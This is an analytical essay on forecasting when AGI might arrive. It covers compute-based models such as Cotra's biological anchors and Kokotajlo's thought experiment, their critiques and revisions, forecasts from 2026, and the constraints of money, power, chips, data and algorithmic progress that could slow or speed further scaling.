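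Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, research-level math problems and a test of command-line work kept rising as models used more tokens, well past the usual token limits. Other tests showed weaker gains. Newer models generally scored higher with large token budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. A test with a small fixed budget can therefore understate a model's abilities, and may understate them more as models improve.

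The results with feedback call for some caution, because the model learns whether each of 999 answers is right, and a scientist working on an open question usually can't. This feedback helped considerably on Humanity's Last Exam. It is realistic for tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, such as writing a program that must pass given tests or a proof that software can verify.

When answers can be checked, accuracy alone is weak evidence of skill. In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) start from Levin search, which eventually finds any checkable answer without learning anything, so the benefit of training is speed. They prove that the maximum speed-up doubles with every bit of information the training data share with the solution. Ten shared bits can make a search about 1,000 times faster, the same gain as running 1,024 attempts in parallel. Achille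 and Soatto conclude that charts of accuracy against model size can mislead, and that success per unit of time or compute is a better measure of intelligence. By that standard, a system that solves a problem using a thousand times more compute than an earlier one is not necessarily more intelligent.

### From the curves to a forecast

The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) is meant to track overall AI progress. A single benchmark is informative only for a while, since early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks, estimating each one's difficulty and each model's capability on a common scale. Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174 in the November 11, 2026 issue of its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, up from the previous best of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In September, Epoch AI had reported that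 the top score was rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point gain equals about four months of progress at that pace.

These figures make it hard to argue that progress has stalled, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of compute, because the ECI trend tracks scores over time. During the two years it covers, developers enlarged their training runs, expanded RL, gave models more time to answer and improved their algorithms, and the index cannot separate these contributions. Continued growth of 14 points a year would be compatible with the present-methods claim, but also with the possibility that scores would level off without a steady supply of new ideas.

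No score on the index corresponds to AGI either. To get from an amount of compute to AGI, a forecaster has to predict the loss or success rate, then the scores on particular tests, and then competence in nearly all intellectual work. Researchers can predict loss or success rates fairly well for models somewhat larger than those they have measured. Hints have made it possible to predict scores on some tests, even when small models fail them completely. There is no fitted curve for predicting competence in nearly all intellectual work, because nobody has yet observed a system that has it.

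## How much compute would be needed, and what does that imply for dates?

No fitted curve extends to AGI, so forecasters have to estimate the necessary compute either by imagining an enormous amount of it and asking what researchers would build, or by looking at how much computation biology used to produce human intelligence. To turn that estimate into a date, they also have to forecast how fast usable compute will grow. The best-known forecast of this kind got the growth wrong, and its estimate of the necessary compute is still untested.

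### A trillion times more compute

Kokotajlo (2021), in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, imagines a fairy who visits Earth in 2016 and makes every computer 12 orders of magnitude ("OOMs") faster. For the next five years, researchers have the same ideas as in real history but a trillion times more compute. AlphaStar's training run of 10²³ FLOP could grow to 10³⁵ in this world. Kokotajlo describes five projects that might use such an amount:

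- *OmegaStar* enlarges AlphaStar to roughly the size of a human brain and trains it on a huge library of video games and on text.
- *Amp(GPT-7)* trains a gigantic language model, then runs an evolutionary search over programs that combine many calls to it. Each stage takes about 10³⁴ FLOP.
- *Crystal Nights* evolves creatures in a simulated world and selects them for intelligence.
- *Skunkworks* gives engineers a million times more compute for each simulation and lets an automatic search try a million times more designs.
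- *Neuromorph* starts from a scan of a human brain and searches for settings that make the simulated brain work, filling in whatever the scan missed.

Kokotajlo first estimated a 90% chance that some form of transformative AI would result, then lowered it to 80% after talking to people who disagreed. He came to think that the scaling laws might flatten, important tasks might require very long practice, or something unforeseen might get in the way.

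One reviewer objected that the five projects describe what goes in and leave readers to imagine what comes out. GPT-3's training budget would already pay for a small version of the evolutionary search in Amp, with 1,600 steps instead of 50,000, and nobody knows what either number would achieve. Another reader tried the arithmetic of Neuromorph on a nematode with 302 neurons. Simulating one day of life for 100 generations of 100 worms, with a realistic model of each neuron, would take

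302 × 86,400 s × 1.2 million FLOP/s × 10,000 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

That cost about $3 at the time, yet the reader knew of no simulation as capable as a worm. Kokotajlo answered that worms may be unusually hard to copy for their size because their genes can specify each neuron individually, but he admitted that he had not studied the research on worms. The exchange suggests that his 80% figure is based more on intuition about large numbers than on the five designs.

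The thought experiment is still useful because it puts a number on a vague argument. Anyone who thinks 10³⁵ FLOP would be enough with the ideas of 2020 should expect transformative AI within a few decades, unless growth in compute slows sharply. Someone who doubts it can accept any forecast of growth and still expect a long wait. The expected date also depends on how the probability is spread below 10³⁵. If someone gives an 80% chance that 10³⁵ would be enough and spreads it evenly over the twelve orders of magnitude, 40% falls on the first six, and Kokotajlo felt confident that if six were enough, transformative AI would come by 2030.

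### Anchors in biology

Kokotajlo was responding to Cotra's 2020 forecast, in which the evolution anchor is one of six estimates. Each uses a biological quantity to estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms. Three of them, the *neural network anchors*, start from the computing speed of the human brain.

Cotra takes the brain's speed to be about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and adds an order of magnitude in case human designs are less efficient. The model therefore performs 10¹⁶ FLOP per *subjective second*, the time it needs to process as much information as a person does in one second. Networks of a given type perform a fairly constant number of operations per weight, which suggests about 3 × 10¹⁴ weights, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses and about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 has. The number of training examples grows almost in proportion to the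 number of weights. That leaves the length of each example, or *effective horizon*, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse:

training compute = FLOP per subjective second × seconds per example × number of examples

As a rough illustration, suppose the model needs one example per weight and each example lasts 30 seconds:

10¹⁶ × 30 × (3 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 10³² FLOP

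The total compute is 10³⁵ FLOP if each example lasts about eight hours and 10³⁸ FLOP if each lasts about a year. The length of an example, called the horizon, affects the total more than anything else in the calculation. Cotra called it her biggest source of uncertainty and considered everything from one second to several years plausible.

Predicting the next word has a very short horizon, because each prediction can be checked immediately against the actual next word. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), explains how a short horizon might be enough for long tasks. A model trained to add a good next sentence to an unfinished essay could write a whole essay by repeating that step, without ever being trained to write whole essays. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the foundation where Cotra worked, reports that technical reviewers found this part of the analysis the most contentious,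 and that some thought Cotra's horizons were too long.

The argument for a long horizon starts from people's ability to master a new job over months. Natural selection shaped that ability by acting on whole lives. If a model has to acquire it in the same way, a single training example might be an entire attempt to learn a profession. Karnofsky estimated in 2021 that training a brain-sized model on tasks that take days, weeks or months would cost about a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world.

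The *genome anchor* keeps the brain's speed but uses only as many weights as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. Cotra doubted that researchers could quickly find a design that does so much with so few adjustable numbers. She also pointed out that a mouse's genome is about the same size. If genome size determined the cost, then training a mouse-sized model to pick up new skills, using examples an hour long, would take

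10¹¹ FLOP/s × 3,600 s × (7.5 × 10⁸) ≈ 3 × 10²³ FLOP

GPT-3 took about this much compute, but in 2020 no model could learn a complex new game in several minutes. In 2023, DeepMind's AdA did learn unfamiliar tasks within minutes, though only in a simulated world made for the purpose. That result weakens the objection.

The *lifetime anchor* counts what one brain does between birth and the age of about 32:

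10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ s = 10²⁴ FLOP

Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000, partly because neural networks need much more experience than people. GPT-3 had read as much as a person could in about 100 lifetimes, and AlphaStar had played for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes. Even the multiplied estimate seemed suspiciously low to her. If it were right, a company could have had a good chance of training a transformative model for between $30 million and $1 billion, which several companies could afford. She therefore ruled out amounts below the compute used to train AlphaStar and reduced the probability of amounts up to 10²⁷ FLOP in every anchor.

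Finally, Cotra gave each anchor a probability of being the right guide. The weights below are hers, and the medians come from Epoch AI's summary:

| Anchor | Median compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon (1 second to 17 minutes) | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon (17 minutes to 12 days) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
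| Neural network, long horizon (12 days to 32 years) | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor | not estimated | 10% |

Cotra's weights on the three smallest anchors add up to 35%, and half the weight on the medium-horizon anchor brings the total to 50%. Her median is therefore around 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, eleven orders of magnitude more than was used to train GPT-3. She gave 10³⁵ FLOP slightly better than even odds of being enough, and Kokotajlo gave it 80% or 90%. Neither had a way to measure these probabilities. Cotra called her weights debatable and dependent on intuition. She put 80% on the long-horizon amount or less being enough, but could see how someone else might say one third.

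### From an amount to a date

Cotra combined the required compute with forecasts of three trends. In the first, spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025 and then doubles every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's output. In the second, a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025, and that amount doubles every two and a half years. In the third, better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years.

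*Effective compute* puts the three trends on one scale. It is the compute in a training run multiplied by the gains in efficiency from better algorithms. If a new algorithm gets the same result with a third of the compute, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP counts as 3 × 10²⁶. With a halving time of two and a half years for algorithms, Cotra's assumptions give

yearly growth = 2^(1/2) × 2^(1/2.5) × 2^(1/2.5) ≈ 1.41 × 1.32 × 1.32 ≈ 2.5

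A billion dollars in 2025 would buy 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Reaching 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP requires 75 million times as much compute, which takes about 20 years at 2.5-fold growth a year. Spending would hit its ceiling a few years before that, which delays the date to the late 2040s.

Cotra's full calculation used the whole range of anchors. Epoch AI reports that it put the probability of transformative AI at about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) gives the same forecast as 10% by 2031 and 50% by 2052. Cotra rounded her median to 2050. She assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if it required more compute than any of the anchors.

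The calculation treats compute as the bottleneck. Karnofsky pointed out that developers also need researchers, experiments and some way to give a model a huge number of attempts at the tasks that matter, which may be prohibitively difficult. But he thought the forecast was more likely to be too late than too early, because researchers might find much more efficient methods and AI that isn't yet transformative could earn money to fund larger training runs.

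### Twenty-two years or twelve

Alexander reviewed the forecast in February 2026, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He writes that its median in the 2050s no longer seems plausible, and that current estimates run from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Cotra herself had moved to 2040 by 2022. His explanation is that effective compute grew much faster than the forecast assumed. John Crox, who compared the assumptions with Epoch AI's data in 2025, found an expected growth of about 3.6-fold a year and an actual growth of about 10.7-fold. The time needed to cross twelve orders of magnitude is

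years = 12 ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth)

- at 3.6-fold a year: 12 ÷ 0.556 ≈ 22 years
- at 10.7-fold a year: 12 ÷ 1.029 ≈ 12 years

Compute would grow a trillionfold from GPT-3's level in 2020, the increase Kokotajlo considered, by about 2042 at the expected rate and by about 2032 at the actual rate. Both dates depend on the growth rate staying constant, which is far from certain. Cotra's median was later than 2042 because she assumed growth would slow after 2025.

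Algorithms account for roughly three quarters of the forecast's shortfall, measured in orders of magnitude. The forecast had effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year and algorithms improving by about 30% a year, which implies growth in raw compute of about 2.8-fold. Algorithms actually improved about threefold a year, and raw compute alone grew 3.6-fold.

Cotra had warned that this was the input she had studied least. Her main source was a paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers can't directly optimize a system that nobody has built. But even the unadjusted rate was only about 1.7-fold a year. Alexander says later research showed that measured progress can differ by an order of magnitude between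 easy and hard tasks. By 2019, matching AlexNet was easy, and researchers had already found most of the savings.

Tom Davidson revised the model in 2023 by adding a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. This moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox ran Davidson's model with Epoch AI's faster growth figures and got 2030. The faster growth moved the date by 13 years, compared with 10 for the feedback loop.

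The choice of anchor also matters less when growth is fast. Each additional order of magnitude delays the date by 1.8 years if compute grows 3.6-fold a year, and by less than one year if it grows 10.7-fold. Covering the thirteen orders of magnitude between the lifetime and evolution anchors would take 23 years at the slower rate and 13 at the faster, if growth could continue that long.

The growth rate also allows a rough check on the anchors. Six years of 10.7-fold annual growth multiplies GPT-3's compute by about 1.5 million, to roughly 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2020 terms. That exceeds the median of the lifetime anchor, but AI has not yet changed the world as much as the industrial revolution did. It is also less than a hundredth of the next anchor, so the last six years provide little evidence about which of the larger amounts is right.

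### Is biology the wrong yardstick?

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in a 2021 essay, calling it a trick that never works. He argued that brains and computers use resources so differently that we can't estimate what one needs from what the other consumes. For example, a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year engineers learned to supply a computer with 20 watts. Yudkowsky also expected a new method to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander compares this to aviation. Nobody could build an airplane in 1900 and people could in 1920, but a steady rate of improvement would poorly describe the change.

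Yudkowsky concluded from this that AGI would probably come before Cotra's date, because if current methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would likely find better ones first. Alexander grants that Yudkowsky was basically right to think Cotra's date was too late, but so far he sees no sign of a new method.

In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), Byrnes, who expects people to design AGI's learning algorithm themselves, objects to a different part of the comparison. He supposes, without fully believing it, that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm that differs fundamentally from deep neural networks, and that people could understand this algorithm and will eventually discover it. If so, the amount of data that today's networks need is irrelevant, because a brain-like algorithm would learn from about as little as a brain does. Rich companies'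 failure to train such a system would also be no evidence against the lifetime anchor, since they cannot run an algorithm that nobody has found.

Byrnes also thinks that Cotra's thousandfold increase in the lifetime anchor partly counts the same inefficiency twice. The figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is already an estimate of what a computer would need to do the brain's work. On the hardware he considered, that speed takes about 200 kilowatts, 10,000 times the brain's 20 watts. Multiplying by another 1,000 because machines are generally less efficient than living things would raise the power to 200 megawatts for no good reason.

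Byrnes guesses that the correction should go the other way. A laptop can multiply two numbers in nanoseconds, but it takes far longer to simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. Similarly, 30 neurons that pass a wave of activity around a loop might be doing something that a programmer could write as a single sine function. Once people understood the algorithm, a training run might cost less than $10 million, and the systems might be ready for industrial use within ten years. Byrnes calls both outcomes plausible, meaning more than 25% likely.

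On these assumptions, compute no longer determines the date, since PaLM's training run in 2022 already exceeded the lifetime figure of 10²⁴ FLOP. The reachable-compute claim would be true, but the present-methods claim might be false. AGI would arrive some years after a discovery that can't be predicted from hardware trends. Cotra mostly set such discoveries aside because she was asking when people could afford to train a transformative model with methods like those of 2020.

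### One bad number or a bad method?

In February 2026, Alexander concluded that Cotra's method had largely worked. He argued that progress did come from compute, that effective compute was a useful measure of it, and that correcting one input would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations. He thinks the strangest anchors did no harm because the very high and very low ones cancel out. Keeping only the brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the forecast date.

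He credits the blogger nostalgebraist with the most useful early criticism, which was that the elaborate model depended on one or two guesses, mainly that computer hardware would keep getting cheaper. Nostalgebraist's secondary example was the forecast for algorithms, which rested on one paper about image classifiers and turned out to be the input that mattered. Marius Hobbhahn had objected that the model was overconfident because it used single numbers for such inputs instead of ranges. Cotra's forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median.

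On the forum LessWrong, a critic answered that the method had failed and that Yudkowsky had been right. The critic accepted that multiplying rough guesses can work well. If a calculation has five inputs and each is off by about a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the result is typically off by a factor of less than five. But this works only if every input has some connection to reality. The critic argued that the number of nematodes that have ever lived has no bearing on how people became intelligent, so an estimate based mostly on nematodes should have cast doubt on the process that produced it. Nor does the process become sound because an absurdly high guess cancels an absurdly low one. A prime minister would be right to replace an economist who reached a sensible average for next year's growth by allowing for both the return of Christ and the arrival of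 generous aliens.

They also disagreed about whether a new method had already arrived. The critic said it had, pointing to models that use more compute on each answer. By one estimate, GPT-5 took less than ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation took about a hundred times as much as the last. If so, much of the recent progress came from a change that Cotra's model left out. Alexander thought the change was real but too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude. A commenter who agreed with him added that long answers soon cost more than hiring a person, so developers cannot repeat the gain indefinitely.

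Alexander is right about the half of the forecast that has been tested. Its trends in spending and prices were fairly close to what happened, but its trend in algorithms was not. He has much less support for the other half, the amount of compute that AGI requires. His evidence is that the corrected model gives 2030, which matches what forecasters now expect. But AGI has not arrived, so that date is untested, and the forecasters' agreement is not independent evidence, since some of them learned to think about the question from Cotra. If AGI does arrive around 2030, that will be some evidence for the anchors, though the date could have other explanations.

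### Forecasts in 2026

Recent forecasts differ widely, partly because they are about different events:

| Forecast | Event | Date | Role of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crox's rerun of Davidson's model (2025) | AGI | 2030 | Largely determines the date |
| One member of the AI Futures Project (mid-2026) | An AI company would rather lose its programmers than its coding AI | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | One input among several |
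| Survey of AI researchers (2023) | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 (median) | Left to each respondent |
| The same survey | Full automation of labor | 2116 (median) | Left to each respondent |

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, calls the event in the second row an *Automated Coder*. In its earlier model, the group estimated the effective compute needed to reach it from the length of the programming tasks that AI could complete. But nobody knew what length would be enough, and people disagreed about whether growth in task length would accelerate. In mid-2026 the group added two indicators, the leading AI company's revenue and *coding uplift*, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers.

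The group's simplest model assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one then has to rise from 1 to 19:

log₂(19 ÷ 1) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Counting from mid-2026, that gives a date of spring 2028. The date depends heavily on today's uplift, which is hard to measure. The wait is 33 months if the uplift is only 1.2, near the top of the range one study found, and 13 months if it is 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's employees.

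This calculation does not use compute, but the AI Futures Project's full model does, because growth in effective compute affects how fast uplift rises. Yet the group has become more cautious about the concept of effective compute. An algorithm is twice as efficient if it achieves the same result with half the compute, so effective compute has no meaning without some measure of capability. The group also increasingly doubts that a single figure for training compute determines what a system can do. Its website now shows the Epoch Capabilities Index by default instead of effective compute.

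Forecasts from task length, uplift and revenue gave nearly the same date, which struck Kokotajlo. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for all three and acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favored numbers that fit their existing views. Their dates also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without a government slowing it down. The dates are for an Automated Coder, which is not AGI. The AI Futures Project separately forecasts when AI will equal or beat the best human specialists in almost every kind of mental work, and it expects that to happen later.

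In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compared forecasting methods. They found that, as of early 2026, compute-based models and prediction markets had central estimates in the 2030s, while some leaders of AI companies expected AGI within one to four years. The large survey of researchers gave much later dates, but it is the oldest of these sources. Its median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 13 years earlier than in the survey a year before, and its median date for full automation was 48 years earlier.

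The 69-year gap between those two medians shows how much the answer depends on the question. In theory, machines that outperform people at every task could do every job, but employers might take a long time to adopt them. Even rewording a question about the same event can move the answer by ten to fifteen years, according to Sarma and colleagues. But people in the same organization who look at the same data still reach very different conclusions, so definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. The field also has no record of AGI forecasts that have come due, so nobody can tell from past performance which method to trust.

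In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of shorter-term AI forecasts that had come due. He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted a score of 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of the year, but models reached 94% by September. Other forecasts predicted progress that was too fast. In mid-2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, and found that progress was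 running at roughly 70% to 90% of the predicted pace.

These results are a reason to give less weight to the late dates in the 2023 survey, whose respondents had not seen any of this progress. They are weaker support for any particular early date. Revenue and benchmark scores can rise faster than expected while some ability that AGI needs improves slowly or not at all. A forecaster who has learned to predict revenue and benchmark scores may still be wrong about when that ability will arrive.

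## What could slow or speed further scaling?

Forecasts based on compute assume that training runs will keep growing and that algorithms will keep improving. Money, construction, chips, time and the supply of text limit the size of a training run. Better algorithms get more out of the same compute, and AI systems now help find them.

### The trends in late 2026

The figures below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on November 5, 2026. An *H100-equivalent* is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

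| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models | grows 5-fold a year (since 2020) |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | grows 2.5-fold a year (since 2024) |
| Chip performance per dollar | grows 1.49-fold a year (since 2023) |
| Largest known data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 | 1.5 million H100-equivalents |
| Time to build a data center that draws a gigawatt | about 2 years |

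These are all estimates, because companies publish few of the underlying numbers. Crox used 3.6-fold yearly growth in training compute. After ten years, fivefold yearly growth would produce 27 times as much compute as 3.6-fold growth.

The size of the largest training run is even less certain. According to Transformer's late-2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI was the only company that might have completed a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, and other estimates put that run closer to 10²⁶. Epoch AI's trend implies 10,000-fold growth since 2020, and 10,000 times GPT-3's compute is 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. So 10²⁷ is a reasonable rough estimate for 2026, though nobody outside the companies can confirm it.

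Projecting from there to 2030 takes one line:

largest run in 2030 = 10²⁷ FLOP × (yearly growth)⁴

An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If training uses 40% of that, one chip does about 10²² FLOP in nine months.

| Yearly growth | Assumption | Largest run in 2030 | H100-equivalents for nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | The trend since 2020 continues | 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 60 million |
| 2.5-fold | Runs grow only as fast as chip sales do now | 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 4 million |
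| 1.5-fold | Spending stays flat and chips improve | 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 500,000 |

Colossus 2 already has three times the number of chips in the last row. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 provide as much computing power as about 20 million H100s. The first row requires three times that much.

### Money

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a leading model rises 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a company that spends $1 billion on a training run in 2026 would have to spend $150 billion on one in 2030. That is less than half of Cotra's ceiling on spending, which is 1% of the largest economy's output.

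Developers also pay for experiments and for serving users, and those costs are growing too. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and related infrastructure between July and September 2026, and that spending is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If that growth continued for four more years, the spending would reach about $10 trillion a year, nearly a third of current US output.

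Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) projects that industry-wide investment in AI chips and data centers will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. If the computing power of chips sold is to grow 2.5-fold a year while a dollar buys 1.49 times as much each year, spending has to grow about 1.7-fold a year (2.5 ÷ 1.49). At that rate, it would reach $8 trillion a year by 2030.

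For a while, the leading developers can increase their compute faster than the world total by taking a larger share of it. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute. If their combined share starts at 20% and grows by a third each year, it will reach about 80% within five years. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as chip production allows. Epoch AI concludes that the current pace cannot last unless AI greatly accelerates economic growth. It does not predict a sudden stop, because developers would keep adding chips even if spending stayed flat.

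### Power, construction and chips

A one-gigawatt data center costs about $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A gigawatt could power about a million American homes. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. At that ratio, the 60 million H100-equivalents in the projection would need 67 gigawatts. If chips did three times as much computation per watt by 2030, the same computing capacity would need about 22 gigawatts.

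OpenAI expects a capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, so 22 gigawatts in 2030 is not far beyond what one company already plans. But that capacity also has to serve users, and no single site comes close to providing it. The largest data center in Epoch AI's projections, Meta's Hyperion, should have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. That is almost enough for the 2.5-fold row of the table. For the 5-fold row, a developer would have to link many sites, which makes training less efficient. Because sites take two years to build, a company that decided now to do a much larger run could not have a new site for it before 2028.

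Chip production limits the industry more tightly than it limits a single training run. The world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025, so manufacturers sold about 13 million H100-equivalents that year. If sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026 and spending then stays flat, better chips alone would still bring the total sold to nearly 300 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2029. A run using 60 million would occupy about a fifth of them. One developer might manage that, but five doing it at once would leave no chips for users.

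Competition for chips has already delayed larger runs. Epoch AI's Josh You told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have taken at least 200,000 of them. OpenAI also needed chips to answer users and run experiments, and RL on a smaller model gave similar gains for much less compute. GPT-5 therefore used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. The shortage of chips and the efficiency of RL explain this decrease at least as well as some commentators' view that scaling had stopped working.

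### Why not train for longer?

A developer without enough chips could let them run for years. The trouble is that a competitor who starts later has better chips and algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and that hardware gains 1.35-fold per dollar, which makes a combined factor of about 4. If a run has to end on a fixed date and lasts *T* years, what it achieves is proportional to its length times the quality of the methods available when it began:

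result ∝ *T* × 4.05^(−*T*)

This gives 0.18 for a three-month run, 0.26 for 8.6 months and 0.18 for eighteen months. The best length is 8.6 months, and a run longer than that loses more by starting earlier than it gains from the extra time.

Training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year and should reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If runs stop getting longer, compute will grow about 3.6-fold a year (5 ÷ 1.4) instead of fivefold, unless developers add chips faster. The calculation assumes that progress is smooth and that a developer cannot adopt a better algorithm partway through a run.

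### The supply of text

In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. How soon developers use it up depends on how they divide compute between model size and data. With the usual 20 tokens per weight,

compute = 6 × (tokens ÷ 20) × tokens = 0.3 × tokens²

A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes 58 trillion tokens, a run of 4 × 10²⁸ about 370 trillion, and a run of 6 × 10²⁹ about 1,400 trillion. On these figures, text would run short before 2030 on the faster trend and around 2030 on the middle one.

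Reusing text makes the shortage less severe. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that a model can be trained on the same text about four times with almost the same benefit as fresh text. Four passes over 300 trillion tokens provide 1,200 trillion. Developers can also put extra compute into a larger model. In the corrected version of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the extra loss from limited data is only 0.011 at 300 trillion tokens, compared with 0.069 at the 1.74 trillion in the earlier example. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the training runs used to fit the formula, and a tiny difference in average loss can hide a large difference in some rare ability. Still, running out of new text would probably not stop pretraining from improving, though each further gain would take more compute.

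### What synthetic data and practice can replace

Developers can have models write training text, known as *synthetic data*. A model can turn a textbook chapter into questions and answers, or write out the steps that the author skipped. Training on this text gives a model more practice with information the original text already contains. Synthetic data can also add new knowledge when a program can check the results. For example, a model might attempt a million math problems, with the developer keeping only the correct solutions. The checker then supplies knowledge the model didn't have, as the rules of Go did for AlphaGo Zero. An RL environment works the same way, but with a simulated task and an automatic score instead of an answer key.

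Without such a check, a model cannot write down facts it had no way of learning. For example, it can describe a drug trial that nobody has run, but it cannot report the actual result. Its mistakes can also build up. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that when each generation of models learns only from the previous generation's output, the rarer kinds of text gradually disappear. Later experiments by other researchers found that keeping the original human text in the training data largely prevents this.

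RL also runs into the limit Turing described, that a pupil learns no more from rewards than the number of rewards allows. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit. If a model with 100 billion weights writes 100,000 tokens before it gets its score, the attempt takes

2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token × 10⁵ tokens = 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP

Pretraining on one token takes 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP, about 30,000 times less, and a token of text carries a few bits of information. RL is still useful because a bit about whether a program works may be far more valuable than a bit about which adjective an author chose. But RL can replace human text only where scores are quick and reliable, as in programming, proofs and games. A strategy for a company or a treatment for a chronic disease may take years to score, and more compute can't shorten the wait without an accurate simulator.

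### How much do better algorithms contribute?

Researchers measure an algorithmic gain by comparing how much compute two methods need to reach the same result. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues used data on hundreds of published language models to estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace that gain to particular inventions. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. The separate effects of all the changes since the LSTM, the recurrent network that transformers replaced, multiply to a 21.7-fold improvement, but the measured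 improvement was 7.9-fold. Even with generous allowances for inventions they did not test, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

They found most of the missing gain when they varied the scale. As compute grows, a transformer's loss falls faster than an LSTM's, so the advantage has no single value. In their experiments it was about 8-fold at an easy target and 29-fold at a harder one that took more compute. They extended the two curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023:

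352 (LSTM to transformer) × 3.7 (better division between size and data) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

The first two factors make up 88% of the total, counted in orders of magnitude. Both depend on scale, so a university group with a small budget would have seen little of this progress.

The largest network in these experiments had 29 million weights, and extrapolating so far beyond it makes the 352 figure sensitive to small errors in the LSTM's curve. There may also be better LSTM settings that nobody has looked for since researchers abandoned the architecture. The study does not test improvements in data, and it stops in 2023, so it leaves out the recent gains from RL and from models that reason at length, which by one estimate are equivalent to ten times more pretraining compute. The finding that gains differ with scale is much better supported than the exact size of any gain.

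Whether algorithmic gains depend on scale matters for forecasts because effective compute multiplies raw compute by algorithmic gains as if the two were independent. If the best gains appear only at large scale, slower growth in compute would also slow algorithmic progress, and researchers would find it harder to recognize a good idea in a small experiment. The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that use only part of their weights for each token. The efficiency of these models grows 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays constant at twice that of an ordinary transformer.

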